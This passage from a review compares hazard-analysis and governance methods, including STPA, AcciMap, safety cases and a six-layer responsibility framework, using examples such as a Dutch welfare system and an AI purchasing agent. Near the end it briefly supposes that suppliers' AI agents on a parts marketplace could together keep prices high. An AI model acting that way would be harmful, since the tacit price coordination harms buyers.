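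The researchers tried their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the list easy to apply and many of its entries relevant. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they tested their own list on their own example and did not compare it with other methods. They also left out managers and regulators above the loop, interactions between AI agents, and interactions with other systems. Their list would therefore help with the finance team's supervision of the purchasing agent, but much less with the platform, the regulator or the suppliers' agents.

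de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a system in actual use. Caseworkers in a Dutch city use a program called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. It applies rules that people have written on the basis of the law, and does not learn from data. The city describes it in an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms that the government uses. The researchers wanted to know how much an outsider could learn about the system's safety from this register.

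The eight participants were four city employees, two employees of the municipal ombudsman (who handles citizens' complaints) and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them joined the mapping workshops, where they received a draft control structure on a large sheet of paper and added what was missing. The researchers combined the six maps and did the rest of the STPA themselves.

According to the register, caseworkers make the final decision, but the analysis showed how this safeguard could fail. A caseworker might trust Avola because it "only" applies the law, and so overlook a decision based on outdated personal data. The citizen could complain, but according to its impact assessment, the city kept no error statistics because errors were too rare to quantify. If staff dealt with each complaint separately, nobody might notice that many had the same cause. The ombudsman would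 also struggle to investigate, because the assessment mentioned "legal tests" of the software without describing them. The register's only information about the assessment was that the city had carried it out.

The researchers correctly conclude that the register alone would not have revealed these scenarios, but the register is not a hazard analysis. Some of the information came from the assessment, which the city had shared with them. No welfare applicants or developers of Avola took part. The researchers did not establish that any of the scenarios had happened, or test a remedy.

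The ombudsman's staff had doubts about the exercise. They added the least to the maps and pointed out that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" shown. They usually want to know how a decision has affected someone's life. A control structure can show that a complaint takes six months to reach the right department, but not that the applicant could not pay the rent while waiting, unless somebody at the workshop lists this as a loss.

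### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often involving software, at much lower cost. In some evaluations, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. This is more convincing than a long list of scenarios, because at least one scenario is known to have happened. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of giving the results.

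Other researchers found smaller differences. Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner (2015), who have also written software for STPA, had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a train door, a car's brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) means listing how each part can fail and what would follow. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time for it. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared FMEA and STPA on a system that helps cars avoid collisions, and got similar results from both.

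The nuclear industry is particularly interested in such comparisons because it relies heavily on event trees, which American engineers developed for a reactor safety study in 1974. An event tree starts with a fault such as a burst pipe and branches at each barrier, depending on whether it works. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and two independent barriers each fail 1% of the time, an accident follows once in 10 million years. This calculation is much less reliable when the same software operates both barriers.

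In 2013 the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, examined STPA alongside fault trees, FMEA and other methods for the digital controls of nuclear plants. It later worked with Sandia National Laboratories on HAZCADS, a procedure that uses STPA to find unsafe control actions and fault trees to help judge how much they matter to the plant. Adding STPA to the industry's calculations without replacing them seems sensible, because fault trees are good at combining known hardware failures, while STPA is better suited to finding software and organisational mistakes that a fault tree's author may not have considered.

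### Effort, judgement and missing probabilities

STPA can take a lot of work. Mylius numbered at least 24 control actions, and checking each against the four types means at least 96 questions, many with several answers, each of which may have several causes. But the work can also be modest. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found flaws that, if discovered earlier, would probably have let the company prevent at least four major incidents. This result may be overstated, because Thomas co-wrote the account of the trial and an incident's cause is easier to recognise afterwards. Even if the engineers found only one such flaw, though, their time was probably a good investment for a company of that size.

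The results depend on the analyst, which is also Thomas's complaint about fault trees. STPA gives analysts more guidance because they have to check every action in the same way. But if they leave a controller out of the control structure, they will not check any of its actions. In the Dutch workshops, for example, civil society staff added ways to complain, city employees added political bodies, and the ombudsman's staff added youth support organisations. Inviting people with different jobs partly solves this, but someone still has to decide whom to invite.

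STPA also does not give probabilities. Suppose one fault in the purchasing agent costs €50 every day, and another costs €100,000 once in 20 years. The first costs about €18,000 a year and the second €5,000 a year on average, but an STPA table does not show which costs more. Mylius replies that data on advanced AI are too sparse for reliable probabilities, and that estimates break down for events without precedent. This is a good reason not to invent a number for the first serious accident of its kind, but a weak one for ignoring the company's records of small, frequent errors.

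The main weakness of these comparisons is that they count scenarios or requirements, not accidents prevented. A longer list may contain more trivial entries, and a company may not act on even an excellent one. Fewer accidents would be better evidence, but accidents are rare. If each plant had a serious accident every 50 years and STPA halved that rate, twenty plants using it for ten years would have two accidents on average instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

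Kroll and colleagues criticise AI companies for risk-reduction "rituals", such as audits and documentation, that nobody has shown to work. Their argument draws heavily on Leveson's, but Leveson's method, STPA, could become such a ritual too. A company can make this less likely by recording which constraints it actually introduced and checking whether later incidents were among those it had listed.

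### AcciMap

Rasmussen, whose ladder of controllers runs from the hazardous process up to government, also devised AcciMap, a chart of an accident's causes. The immediate causes are at the bottom, more remote ones are on the levels above, and arrows show how one led to another. Investigators have used it to study aircraft accidents, disease outbreaks and a gas plant explosion, among other things.

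An AcciMap of the Überlingen collision would have the two descending aircraft at the bottom, with the air traffic controller's late instruction and the disconnected telephones above them. The managers who tolerated single-person night shifts would be higher up, and ICAO's contradictory documents would be near the top. The chart would show how decisions at different levels combined to produce the accident. It would also make it harder to blame only the controller, because it would show what put him in that position.

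An AcciMap shows what caused what, but usually not how long each controller had to act or what else they could have done. For example, it would connect the telephone work to the collision without showing how early the warning appeared in Karlsruhe. Leveson's method for investigating accidents, CAST, uses a control structure, as STPA does. A company that has already completed an STPA analysis can therefore reuse its drawing of the control structure after an accident, which should make the investigation faster.

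### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It is used to decide whether to approve the system. STPA mainly produces reasons why a system might be unsafe, and a safety case has to show that the company has dealt with them.

Mylius describes how to build a safety case from a hazard analysis. The top claim might be that the purchasing agent is safe to use on this marketplace. It rests on claims that the company has prevented each loss, which rest on claims about each hazard, and so on down to the individual scenarios. The bottom level is evidence, such as a test showing that suspending the agent also withdraws its open offers. If the platform changes its cancellation rules, the company can follow the links upwards to see which claims no longer hold.

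Safety cases tend to neglect learning. The people who write them usually want approval, so they have a reason to look for evidence that the system is safe and to stop once they have enough. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. A safety case can still be useful if someone independent tries to refute it and the company reopens it when conditions change.

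### The Social Responsibility Stack

*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes a six-layer control structure that also covers values such as fairness and human autonomy. The first layer turns values into measurable limits, and the second examines how the system may affect people and institutions. The third builds safeguards into the software, and the fourth helps users decide when to trust it. The fifth monitors the system in use. In the sixth, at the top, a governance board sets the limits and can order changes, advised by a council of affected people.

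One of the measures is the share of decisions that involve meaningful human review, which must be at least 80% in an illustrative scorecard. Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 decisions a month and software makes 250 of them without such review. The share is then 75%, so the office has to respond, for instance by adding reviewers or returning to an earlier version of the software. Basir recommends the smallest intervention that brings the system back within its limits.

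The Social Responsibility Stack explains how an organisation can keep a running AI system within socially acceptable limits. Its main strength is that it makes someone set a numerical limit and decide in advance what happens when the system crosses it. But the number may not measure the value it is meant to protect. For example, an overworked official could raise the score to 80% by approving 50 more cases without reading them, if the office counts this as meaningful review. Basir uses the same symbol for a second measure of autonomy, based on how many of a user's actions are forced or irreversible, and a system could pass one test and fail the other.

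The proposal is a design illustrated with examples from hospitals, cooperating vehicles and public benefits, but no organisation has tried it in any of these settings. Basir acknowledges that it needs trained auditors and a board able to act, and that it may become symbolic without them.

It tends to neglect coordination. It includes checks between cooperating vehicles, but it places one governance board above the system and does not explain what happens when several boards disagree. On the parts marketplace, the manufacturer and each supplier could have their own board and limits. Each board might find that its own agents stayed within its limits, even while the suppliers' agents together kept prices high.
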